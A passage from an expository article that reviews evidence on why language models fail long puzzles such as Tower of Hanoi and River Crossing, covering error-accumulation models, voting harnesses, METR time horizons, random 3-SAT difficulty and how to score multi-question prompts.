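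In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They shared a memory, but each had to work out the current position from its partner's latest moves. The pair did worse and had difficulty with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal. Token use stayed high throughout, so the models failed without stopping early. Having to reconstruct the position may have caused some of the extra difficulty.

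Su and colleagues removed that burden by connecting models to a simulated puzzle. The model moved one disk at a time with a tool call, a structured request that software carries out. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see the full history of its moves. Khan and colleagues also suggested that as the text gets longer, models lose track of what they wrote earlier and make illegal moves. In this set-up, the model sees the current position at every step, so it has much less to remember.

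The help did not prevent the collapse, which came with fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once. As in the Spanish dialogue experiment, the models went in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player that picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the choices became less like either player's. The models followed fixed habits that no longer suited the position, whereas confusion alone should have made their choices more like the random player's.

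Su and colleagues suggest that writing the full list lets a model recite a solution it saw in training, which is harder to do one move at a time. That would explain why models do worse on the one-move version, and would also mean that success on the original test overstates what they can work out. But the evidence is thin. Su and colleagues tested only two models with the simulated puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, and didn't repeat the runs. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about the reasoning models the Apple study focused on.

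Shorter requests can work when models also get other help. Pushkin and Abbé's success with Checker Jumping depended on a supplied strategy and on voting, and Gemini and the models in Su's study had neither. If answer length had been the main obstacle, dividing the answer up should have clearly improved the results without that help.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also tried a different answer format. He asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks by writing a Lua function that prints the solution. The full list of moves would be far too long for the models to write out. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He gives no figures, and explains in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable sample. Of the four models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also in the Apple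 study.

The main weakness of this test is that it can't show how performance changes with problem size, which is what the Apple study measured. Even a large sample wouldn't fix this. The same function solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so a program for fifteen is no harder to write than a program for three. The test shows whether a model knows the general method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues had already put the method in the prompt and found that models still collapsed, so they could accept Lawsen's result without changing their conclusion about execution.

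Khan and colleagues, three Pfizer employees writing in a personal capacity, ran a more demanding test with River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid solutions only for trivial cases. It also labeled some solvable puzzles logically impossible. One case had five pairs and a boat that holds three. By Lawsen's rough estimate of four crossings per pair, the solution takes about twenty crossings, so its length can't have been the problem.

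With access to Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, solved that case and several smaller ones. Both typically wrote a breadth-first search, a program that checks every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal. Khan and colleagues then raised the number of pairs to twenty and the boat's capacity to four. GPT-4o dismissed a full search as too slow, used a faulty shortcut, and presented an invalid solution without detecting the error. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but the model tested it in a simulation and, when it failed, replaced it with one that worked.

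Khan and colleagues argue that the collapse measures an "agentic gap", meaning that the models can reason but have no suitable way to act. Their evidence is a few ChatGPT conversations, and they report no success rates over repeated trials. On the five-pair puzzle, Python helped by running a search that o4-mini could not complete reliably in text. Because Python did part of the reasoning, this result doesn't show that o4-mini could have done that part itself in a different answer format. GPT-4o's failure shows that a tool doesn't help much when the model follows a wrong plan without checking it.

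### Which ability the puzzles should measure

Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of tools because they wanted to know how models reason, and a correct answer from a program wouldn't show that. Code for these puzzles is common and probably appears in the training data. They cite John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language, and argue that a model could likewise use a tool effectively without understanding the puzzle. They also doubt that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools. They do see value in tools when no ready-made program exists and the model has to reason its way to one.

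The point about training data is a good reason to discount Lawsen's result. The Chinese room is a poor argument for testing execution by hand, because the person in the room executes the rules by hand perfectly. If that doesn't show understanding, neither does a flawless list of 1,023 moves. Researchers can test whether poor execution leads to poor programming. The o4-mini conversations are a small piece of evidence that it doesn't have to, and Chan points out that by mid-2025 models could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour.

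Chan accepts that models may be unable to carry out hundreds or thousands of steps by hand without a mistake, but he denies that this makes them incapable of general reasoning. He would probably make an error himself writing out 1,023 moves, and would use a script instead. He considers knowing when to write a program and being able to explain a method to be parts of intelligence. He also asks why the model should be judged on its own when people use it with software that runs code. Marcus, by contrast, holds machines to a higher standard than people.

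Both sides can agree on nearly all the results and still disagree about what to call them. The models know the Tower of Hanoi algorithm and can write it as a program, but they make mistakes when they apply it move by move. Someone who will use a model with a code interpreter has good reason to care most about whether it can write the program. But many long jobs don't reduce to a short program. An agent repairing a large piece of software must base each step on what happened before, so keeping track over many steps matters even with tools. For such uses, a failure at eight disks is a warning, although how far it carries over to practical work is a separate question.

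Khan and colleagues propose that evaluators test every model both with and without tools and report the two results separately, so that a single score doesn't stand for two abilities. This wouldn't solve the problem of memorised code. To address that, evaluators would have to change the puzzle, for example by forbidding direct moves between the first and third pegs of Tower of Hanoi. The standard program would then make illegal moves. A correct solver has to move the smaller disks all the way between the outer pegs three times and the largest disk twice, so the number of moves for N disks is L(N) = 3L(N − 1) + 2, which gives 3^N − 1. Five disks take 242 moves, about as many as eight disks take in the ordinary puzzle. If a model wrote a correct program for this version but failed to list the moves, that would show it can work out a method it is less likely to have memorised but has difficulty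 carrying it out.

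## The case that long tasks fail through accumulated errors

Neither the output budget nor giving up can explain the failures with seven or eight disks. Accumulated errors can explain them even if the models have a method, because a model that makes occasional mistakes will rarely finish a long task without one.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, and a single wrong step fails the attempt, then it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. Lawsen applies this to an answer of 10,000 tokens. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would produce a perfect answer less than 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would do so less than 0.005% of the time.

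Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task the model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

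### How a steady error rate produces a cliff

Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one. If the model gets each move right with the same probability p, its success rate with N + 1 disks is therefore the square of its rate with N disks, multiplied by p. Squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it, but squaring 0.43 gives 0.18, and squaring that gives 0.03.

The result for DeepSeek-R1 in the Apple study allows a rough test. The model solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of the responses that Shojaee and colleagues analysed. Since that puzzle takes 255 moves, p^255 = 0.182, and p is about 0.9933. The same p gives these predictions for other sizes:

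| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 90% |
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (used to set p) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

The chance of an error is 0.7% per move in every row, but a graph of success against the number of disks would show a collapse between seven and nine. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1 collapsed at nine disks. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time, so a score of zero at nine disks is not surprising.

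This is a weak test, because a wide range of error rates would pass it. The 18.2% could come from four successes in 22 responses, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 40%. The prediction for nine disks would then range from 0.3% to 16%.

The formula is much less accurate for the short puzzles. At R1's error rate on Tower of Hanoi, a model should solve River Crossing with three pairs 93% of the time and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour 85% of the time. Yet most models collapsed at these sizes. To succeed less than once in 25 attempts, a model would have to get about a quarter of its river crossings wrong, or one in eight of its checker moves. A model with error rates that high has no reliable way to choose or carry out moves, and the length of the task plays only a minor part in its failures.

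### Errors that come sooner on larger puzzles

If the error rate is constant, the first error should also come at about the same move however many disks there are, provided the solution is long enough to reach that point. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. They take this as a sign that the model applies its strategy inconsistently.

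Whether the finding contradicts a constant error rate depends on how many runs it is based on. If the model makes an error on one move in a hundred, a single run fails within the first 50 moves about 39% of the time and gets past move 100 about 37% of the time. Comparing one twelve-disk run with one ten-disk run would then produce the reported pattern about once in seven tries. The paper says in one place that models "sometimes" fail in this order, which would fit such single-run comparisons. But if the two positions are averages over 25 runs each, a twofold difference in this direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

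Claude's almost perfect results with five disks are stronger evidence against a constant error rate. If "almost perfect" means 95% over 31 moves, Claude made about one error in 600 moves. At that rate, half of its runs with ten disks should have passed move 400 without an error, but the first error came at around move 100. Claude therefore made errors several times as often on the larger puzzle, so p^n with a fixed p can't fit both results.

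Larger boards might be harder to handle, accuracy might fall as the response gets longer, or the model might change its approach. Chan observed a change of approach in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stopped working through the moves at nine or more disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked several models for one move at a time, each in a separate call, and found that the error rate stayed nearly the same as they added disks. They didn't test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their result makes it less likely that the larger boards themselves were the difficulty.

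### Why errors persist at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether unlucky token choices over a long answer were causing the collapse. R1 still collapsed on all four puzzles. On Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause.

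The experiment shows that the model would not have succeeded by always taking its most probable token. Accumulated errors could still explain the failure, because the most probable token can be wrong. If that happens on one board in every 150, a model working through 255 boards will probably make at least one mistake, and at temperature zero it will repeat that mistake on every run.

Repeating runs at temperature zero also adds little information. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, so 25 runs are close to a single run copied 25 times. If R1 has an 18% chance of solving the puzzle, there is an 82% chance that this single run fails and the model appears to have collapsed.

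The Blocks World results fit this account. At temperature zero, R1 collapsed with only four blocks. With random sampling, it solved that puzzle 44.1% of the time and didn't collapse until thirty blocks. The four-block puzzle takes seven moves, which is too few for many small slips to add up, but a single mistake repeated on every run would be enough to lower the success rate from 44.1% to zero. A more informative experiment would keep the temperature at zero and vary the starting position so that each run is a new test, for example by asking the model to finish Tower of Hanoi from many different legal arrangements of eight disks.

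### Accuracy within a long run

The formula assumes that the last step is no harder than the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

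All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The error rate per turn rose as the run went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may follow a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

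Self-conditioning can't explain the Apple scores in any simple way. A single illegal move fails an attempt, so errors that follow from it don't change the result. The result depends on how accuracy changes while everything so far is correct, and only the effect of length applies during that period. However, reasoning models write drafts before they answer, so an error in an early draft could still affect the final list.

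Reasoning models also appear to resist the effect. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may train the models to focus on solving the task rather than continuing the text, or the models may start afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning after every turn.

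Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one response. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one response | Implied errors at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
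| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The last column comes from the formula for H with s = 0.8. These models date from 2025, and the task is simpler than the Apple puzzles. A sum can be split into parts and added in any order, whereas each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the current board. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, whose product is harder to split up. The pattern was similar. Models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed much longer chains with it.

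They conclude that Apple's researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models began by following a correct plan. This explanation is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where models make dozens of correct moves before their first error. It fits River Crossing poorly, because models go wrong there by the fourth crossing.

### Recovering from errors

The p^n formula also assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, relied on the same assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Lawsen objects that such arguments leave out a model's ability to recognise its limits and adapt. His evidence is that models cut long answers short, which avoids errors but doesn't correct any.

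If a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If R1, with its 0.7% error rate, repaired nine out of ten errors, its predicted success rate on eight disks would rise from 18% to 84%. Asking a model to check its work doesn't guarantee that it will repair its errors. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, Gemma3 models did better early on but ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

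Meyerson and colleagues used the harness, rather than the model, to correct errors. They set out to solve Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. For each move, the model received the current board, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the resulting board. The harness collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded badly formatted answers. It also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about 0.1% to about 10% once answers exceeded roughly 700 tokens.

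If there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be effectively zero. The system solved the puzzle without error.

This is the best evidence that accumulated errors can account for the collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method and corrected errors at each step without changing the model, and the collapse disappeared, even with twelve more disks than the number at which R1 began to fail. But they also removed the long response, so their result doesn't show how much of the original collapse came from occasional slips and how much from accuracy falling as the text grew. The experiment also needed over three million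 calls to the model, and it didn't test whether the model could have devised the strategy.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In two test runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice, which suggests that its errors were mostly independent. But a few steps in the full puzzle had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

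On Checker Jumping, whether the model succeeds depends on such steps. Most steps had an error rate close to zero, apart from the few boards where Pushkin and Abbé found rates above 50%. On Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. An average p doesn't show this difference. If a model gets 194 steps right every time and the remaining one right 40% of the time, its average accuracy is 99.7%, but its success rate is 40%. By the formula above, voting would lower the chance of getting that one step right from 40% to 23%.

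Their system, LEAD, gets past these steps by combining predictions that start from different positions. On the hardest step of a puzzle with fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when its response began at that step, and every time when it began two steps earlier and worked forward. The chance of an error depends on what the model has just written as well as on the board, and in this case having just written correct steps helped. With thirteen checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without the extra steps of lookahead, and to zero when the system stopped combining predictions from different starting points.

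The term "accumulated errors" is misleading for Checker Jumping. The models fail at a few particular boards, and length matters because longer puzzles contain more of these boards.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, rather than by the number of puzzle moves. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against that time. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates.

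The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation for the shape of such curves. In his half-life model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), which is p^n with minutes in place of steps. This chance is 80% when t is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, however capable the model is.

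METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Given that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts that Opus 4.5 should fail 6% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but the failure rate on METR's curve is 20%. Given how well Opus 4.5 does on long tasks, it fails more short ones than a single constant rate can explain.

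One possible reason is that some tasks fail whatever their length. They might need knowledge or a tool the agent lacks, or they might be broken, like the seven tasks that METR excluded for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If 16% of tasks always fail and the rest follow the half-life model with a half-life of about 6.4 hours, the result matches both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. This is only an illustration, because two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two measurements. Researchers can test it by checking whether the model fails about 16% of even the shortest tasks.

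The mismatch could also arise if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents would then fail mainly on the harder short tasks and succeed mainly on the easier long ones. The effect would be similar if agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, while choosing an approach, and can repair later mistakes by running tests. The 80% horizon is also a point on a fitted curve, so part of the mismatch may come from the shape of the curve METR chose.

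Running the same tasks repeatedly would help separate these explanations. If failures come from random slips, an agent that fails a half-hour task should usually pass it on another attempt. If it fails the same tasks every time, their length is not the reason, and evaluators need to look at the tasks themselves.

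## Whether a larger instance is a harder one

Evaluators often use the number of objects or the length of the solution as a measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues compared accuracy with solution length for three reasoning models and found that accuracy falls as solutions to the same puzzle get longer, but that length is not a reliable way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. The models solved more than 50% of Tower of Hanoi instances that take around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles with much shorter solutions.

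Scarce training examples may explain part of this gap, but the puzzles also differ in how hard it is to find the right move, which solution length doesn't measure.

### Choosing the next move

The *branching factor* is the number of legal moves at a typical step. In Tower of Hanoi it is never more than three. The smallest disk can move to either of the other two pegs, and at most one move is possible between those two pegs, because only the smaller of their top disks can move. A solver can finish in the minimum number of moves by moving the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk on the turns in between. Lawsen gives the puzzle a branching factor of 1, which is right only for a solver who already knows such a method.

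A solver can also undo any legal move in Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping never offers more than four legal moves, but checkers can't go backward, so a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable. With two checkers of each colour, if the front red checker slides into the gap and the other red checker slides up behind it, both moves are legal but no checker can then move. This helps explain why models fail Checker Jumping at shorter lengths than Tower of Hanoi, though the miswritten boards that Pushkin and Abbé found also contribute.

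Blocks World is harder when the solver needs a shortest plan than when any plan will do. If the table has unlimited room, finding some plan is easy, because the solver can put every block on the table and then build the target stacks, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding a shortest plan is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Lawsen cites a 2001 paper by Slaney and Thiébaux, *Blocks World revisited*, for this contrast and for the result that a near-shortest plan takes linear time to find.

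Lawsen argues that the Apple study set the models the harder problem, citing an instruction in its prompt to find the "minimum sequence of moves". The revised paper's prompt has no such instruction, so his objection holds only if the models saw the wording he quotes. NP-hardness also can't explain a failure with four blocks, because it describes how the worst-case work grows as the number of blocks increases. Lawsen estimates that the number of possible moves at each step grows with the square of the number of blocks, but the Apple version has only three stacks, which allow at most six.

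Shojaee and colleagues reply that a higher branching factor matters only for large instances. A search for an 11-move River Crossing solution covers far fewer possibilities than one for a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. This comparison holds for a solver that searches blindly, but one that knows the Tower of Hanoi method doesn't need to search, so the number of possibilities isn't a good measure of that puzzle's difficulty.

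### River Crossing with a hundred pairs

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* shows that a larger puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, which excluded six or more pairs with a boat for three. They used boats for two, three and four people and between two and 100 pairs, and ran ten trials of each combination. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble, and used the most tokens, with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

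The larger puzzle has a simple solution. With a boat for four, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody can break the rule. Each round trip moves one more pair across, and the method takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs.

With a boat for three, keeping the pairs together gets nobody across, because the pair that crosses has to bring the boat back. Five pairs can cross in eleven trips, but only by separating:

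1. Three actors cross and one returns.
2. Three actors cross and two return.
3. Three agents cross to join their actors, and one pair returns.
4. The three agents still on the near bank cross.
5. One actor goes back and fetches the other three in two trips.

The third stage is easy to miss because a pair that has already crossed has to go back.

| | Five pairs, boat for three | 100 pairs, boat for four |
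|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 200 |
| Legal first crossings | 30 | about 4.1 million |
| Crossings in the solution above | 11 | 197 |
| Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro | hardest of all the puzzles tested | solved reliably |

The number of people, the branching factor and the solution length all rank these two puzzles in the wrong order of difficulty. The hundred-pair puzzle has millions of legal openings, but a solver can ignore nearly all of them because one short routine works from start to finish.

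Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The two puzzles also differ in both the number of pairs and the size of the boat. A cleaner test would keep five pairs and change only the boat, since five pairs can cross in seven trips by the simple routine if the boat holds four.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the result by how tightly the rules constrain the solution. Five is the largest number of pairs that can cross with a boat for three, so they expect few valid routes and little room for error. But they also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and the same boat have more solutions, although by their own rule those puzzles have none. Being at the limit also doesn't always make a puzzle hard for Gemini. It had little trouble with the boat-for-two puzzles they tested, including the one with three pairs, the largest number that can cross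 in such a boat. The three-pair puzzle is a classic, though, so Gemini may have seen its solution in training.

### Where random problems are hardest

Researchers have studied the effect of tight constraints most thoroughly in *satisfiability* problems, in which a solver must assign true or false to each of n variables to meet all m conditions. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition, or *clause*, lists three variables with a value for each. An assignment meets the clause if at least one of the three variables has its listed value.

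Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, rewrote these problems as restaurant orders. Each variable is a dish, and each clause is a diner who likes or dislikes each of three dishes. A diner is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The solver has to find an order that satisfies everyone or report that none exists. In a random problem, each diner's three dishes are chosen at random, and so is whether the diner likes or dislikes each one.

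Every diner rules out one in eight of the possible orders, so the average number of orders that satisfy everyone is

2^n × (7/8)^m

Ten dishes allow 1,024 orders. With 20 diners, about 71 of these satisfy everyone on average, and with 43 diners, about three do. With 80 diners, the average is 0.02, so at most about one problem in forty has a solution.

The ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, therefore controls how tightly constrained a random problem is. With many variables, nearly all random 3-SAT problems with a ratio below about 4.27 have a solution, and nearly all those with a higher ratio have none. Hazra and colleagues trace the study of this transition to *Where the really hard problems are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991). Kirkpatrick and Selman studied it in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions* (1994), and Crawford and Auton in *Experimental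 results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT* (1996).

In 2026, Carenini gave the first proof that the threshold settles at a fixed ratio, and an internal OpenAI model produced another shortly afterwards. Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Friedgut's earlier theorem established a sharp transition but left open whether its location kept shifting as the number of variables grew. The new theorem covers every clause size from three up but doesn't give the threshold's value, so the figure of 4.27 still rests on calculations from physics and on experiments.

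Conventional solvers take longest near this threshold. A typical solver sets one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. With few clauses, most choices work and it soon finds a solution. With many clauses, contradictions appear after a few choices, so it can quickly rule out whole groups of assignments. Near the threshold, according to *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026), there are too few solutions for the solver to find one early, and the problem is not rigid enough to produce contradictions quickly. The solver therefore follows many long series of choices before finding that they fail.

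Adding clauses always makes the problem longer, but beyond the threshold it also makes the problem easier to solve. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found a similar narrow band between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable problems when the conditions were written in ordinary sentences instead of logical notation.

### Language models across the threshold

Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random problems with up to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. The models did well at low and high ratios, but near the threshold the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell to about 10%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, wrote more reasoning near the threshold and did better there than the others did on easy problems.

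Guessing works best when there are few diners or many, so the dip doesn't show that the weaker models were solving the easy problems. A random order satisfies ten diners about 26% of the time but 43 diners only 0.3% of the time, and with 80 diners "no solution" is nearly always correct. Hazra and colleagues found that most models' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that work, as it would if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. Its reasoning included systematic search with backtracking, although it sometimes stopped too soon or overlooked a clause.

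They conclude that a problem's difficulty explains the drop in accuracy better than its size does. Their problems are too small to settle this, since even the hardest has only 1,024 possible assignments.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on problems with 75 variables and ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 problems at each ratio. Most models were nearly always right at 3.5 and nearly always wrong from 5.0 up, because they called almost every problem satisfiable. GPT-5 and o1 did much better at the high ratios, but this time no model's accuracy dipped at the threshold and then recovered above it.

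Zhang and colleagues made pairs of problems that differ by a single edit. Only one problem in each pair has a solution, and a model gets credit only for classifying both correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit. They kept the ratio between about 3.5 and 4.0 and changed the number of variables. The models classified most pairs correctly with five or ten variables, but often scored below 20% from 25 variables on. A model that guesses "satisfiable" 80% of the time would get 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pairs right, so many of these scores are no better than guessing. GPT-5 classified 79% of pairs correctly at 25 variables and 35% at 50, though only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished.

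Size therefore matters when the ratio stays in a narrow range. But neither the ratio nor the work a solver does reliably predicts which problems a language model will get wrong. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with nearly the same ratio. Both encode a network in which each node needs an odd or even number of active links, and these requirements can't all be met at once. One kind uses a ladder-shaped network, and the other uses a network with much more tangled links. At the largest size, a standard solver hit about 51 times as many dead ends on the tangled networks as on the ladders.

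If models found the same formulas hard, they should have done better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. Averaged across the three models, the difference was less than 2 points. On another kind of formula, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% when the variables were renamed and the clauses shuffled. These changes don't affect the logic, so the model was evidently responding to how the formula looked.

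This is good evidence against using solver effort to predict the accuracy of these three models, but weak evidence about reasoning models. Verma excluded the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b from the main comparison because it gave no verdict on 78% of the problems. The models also only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and "unsatisfiable" was correct for every ladder and tangled network, so accuracy depended heavily on how readily a model gives that answer. Verma also tested the models on smaller formulas, for which the gap in solver effort was narrower.

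### When size is a useful measure

Other kinds of puzzle have the same problem with size. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has easy and hard versions of 15 types of puzzle, with difficulty set by measured results. The obvious measure of size increased from easy to hard in only eight of them. In five, the harder versions came from changes such as hidden information or different constraints. In the other two, the puzzles got shorter as they got harder. The Sudoku puzzles, for example, all use the same 9 × 9 grid, but the designers reduced the number of filled-in cells from 41 to 33, which gives the solver less information and more cells to fill.

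Size predicts difficulty better when the puzzles are otherwise alike. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house and what they own. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, got 22% of the large puzzles wrong and 80% of the extra-large ones. Adding houses or attributes means the model has to make more deductions of a similar type.

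An evaluator testing how size affects a model should keep the rules and the tightness of the constraints as constant as possible. In random 3-SAT, this means adding clauses and variables in proportion. In River Crossing, this is harder because adding pairs without changing the boat's capacity brings the puzzle closer to the point where no solution exists. If accuracy falls between three and five pairs with a three-person boat, the cause could be the extra people or the tighter constraint.

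### Several questions in one prompt

The formula for errors over many steps also applies when a prompt holds several unrelated questions and only a fully correct response earns credit. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the chance that all k answers are right is p^k. At 90% per question, that is 59% for five questions and 35% for ten. The score therefore falls as questions are added, even if answering them together makes none of them harder.

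*Interference* occurs when the other questions in a prompt lower accuracy on a question. To detect it, evaluators need to compare the combined score with a baseline, the product of the model's success rates on each question separately. If the questions differ in difficulty, averaging the rates before multiplying makes the baseline too high. If a model always answers one question correctly and another half the time, its chance of answering both correctly without interference is 50%, but squaring the average rate of 75% gives 56%. An evaluator who used the average could therefore mistake a score of 50% for evidence of interference.

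The baseline also assumes that the answers are independent. For pairs of formulas presented in separate prompts, Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of getting both right is exactly the product of the two success rates plus their covariance, which is positive when the model tends to get both right or both wrong together. For k questions with the same success rate p, the combined score can be as high as p and as low as 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. Five questions at 90% can therefore give a combined score from 50% to 90% without any interference. A score of 55% is below the baseline of 59%, but it could arise just because the model's mistakes fall on different runs. Only a true rate below 50% would prove that accuracy on at least one question had dropped.

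A combined score above the baseline doesn't rule out interference either. Suppose accuracy on each of the five questions drops to 80% in the combined prompt, but the model makes all its mistakes on the same runs. It would get all five right 80% of the time, well above the 59% baseline, despite doing worse on every question.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by scoring each question separately, when it is asked alone and when it is part of the combined prompt. They should also vary the order of the questions, in case the model does worse on later ones, and multiply the output budget by the number of questions. Otherwise, the model would have to answer five questions with the tokens it had for one, and a drop in scores could come from the smaller budget per question.

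In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 classified both formulas correctly in 79% of pairs with 25 variables when each formula had its own prompt. For comparison, researchers could put two formulas in one prompt and see whether accuracy on each falls. They should choose formulas from different pairs, because a model that sees two nearly identical formulas might guess that only one has a solution, and comparing them could make the task easier.

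## Token, time and machine limits in current benchmarks

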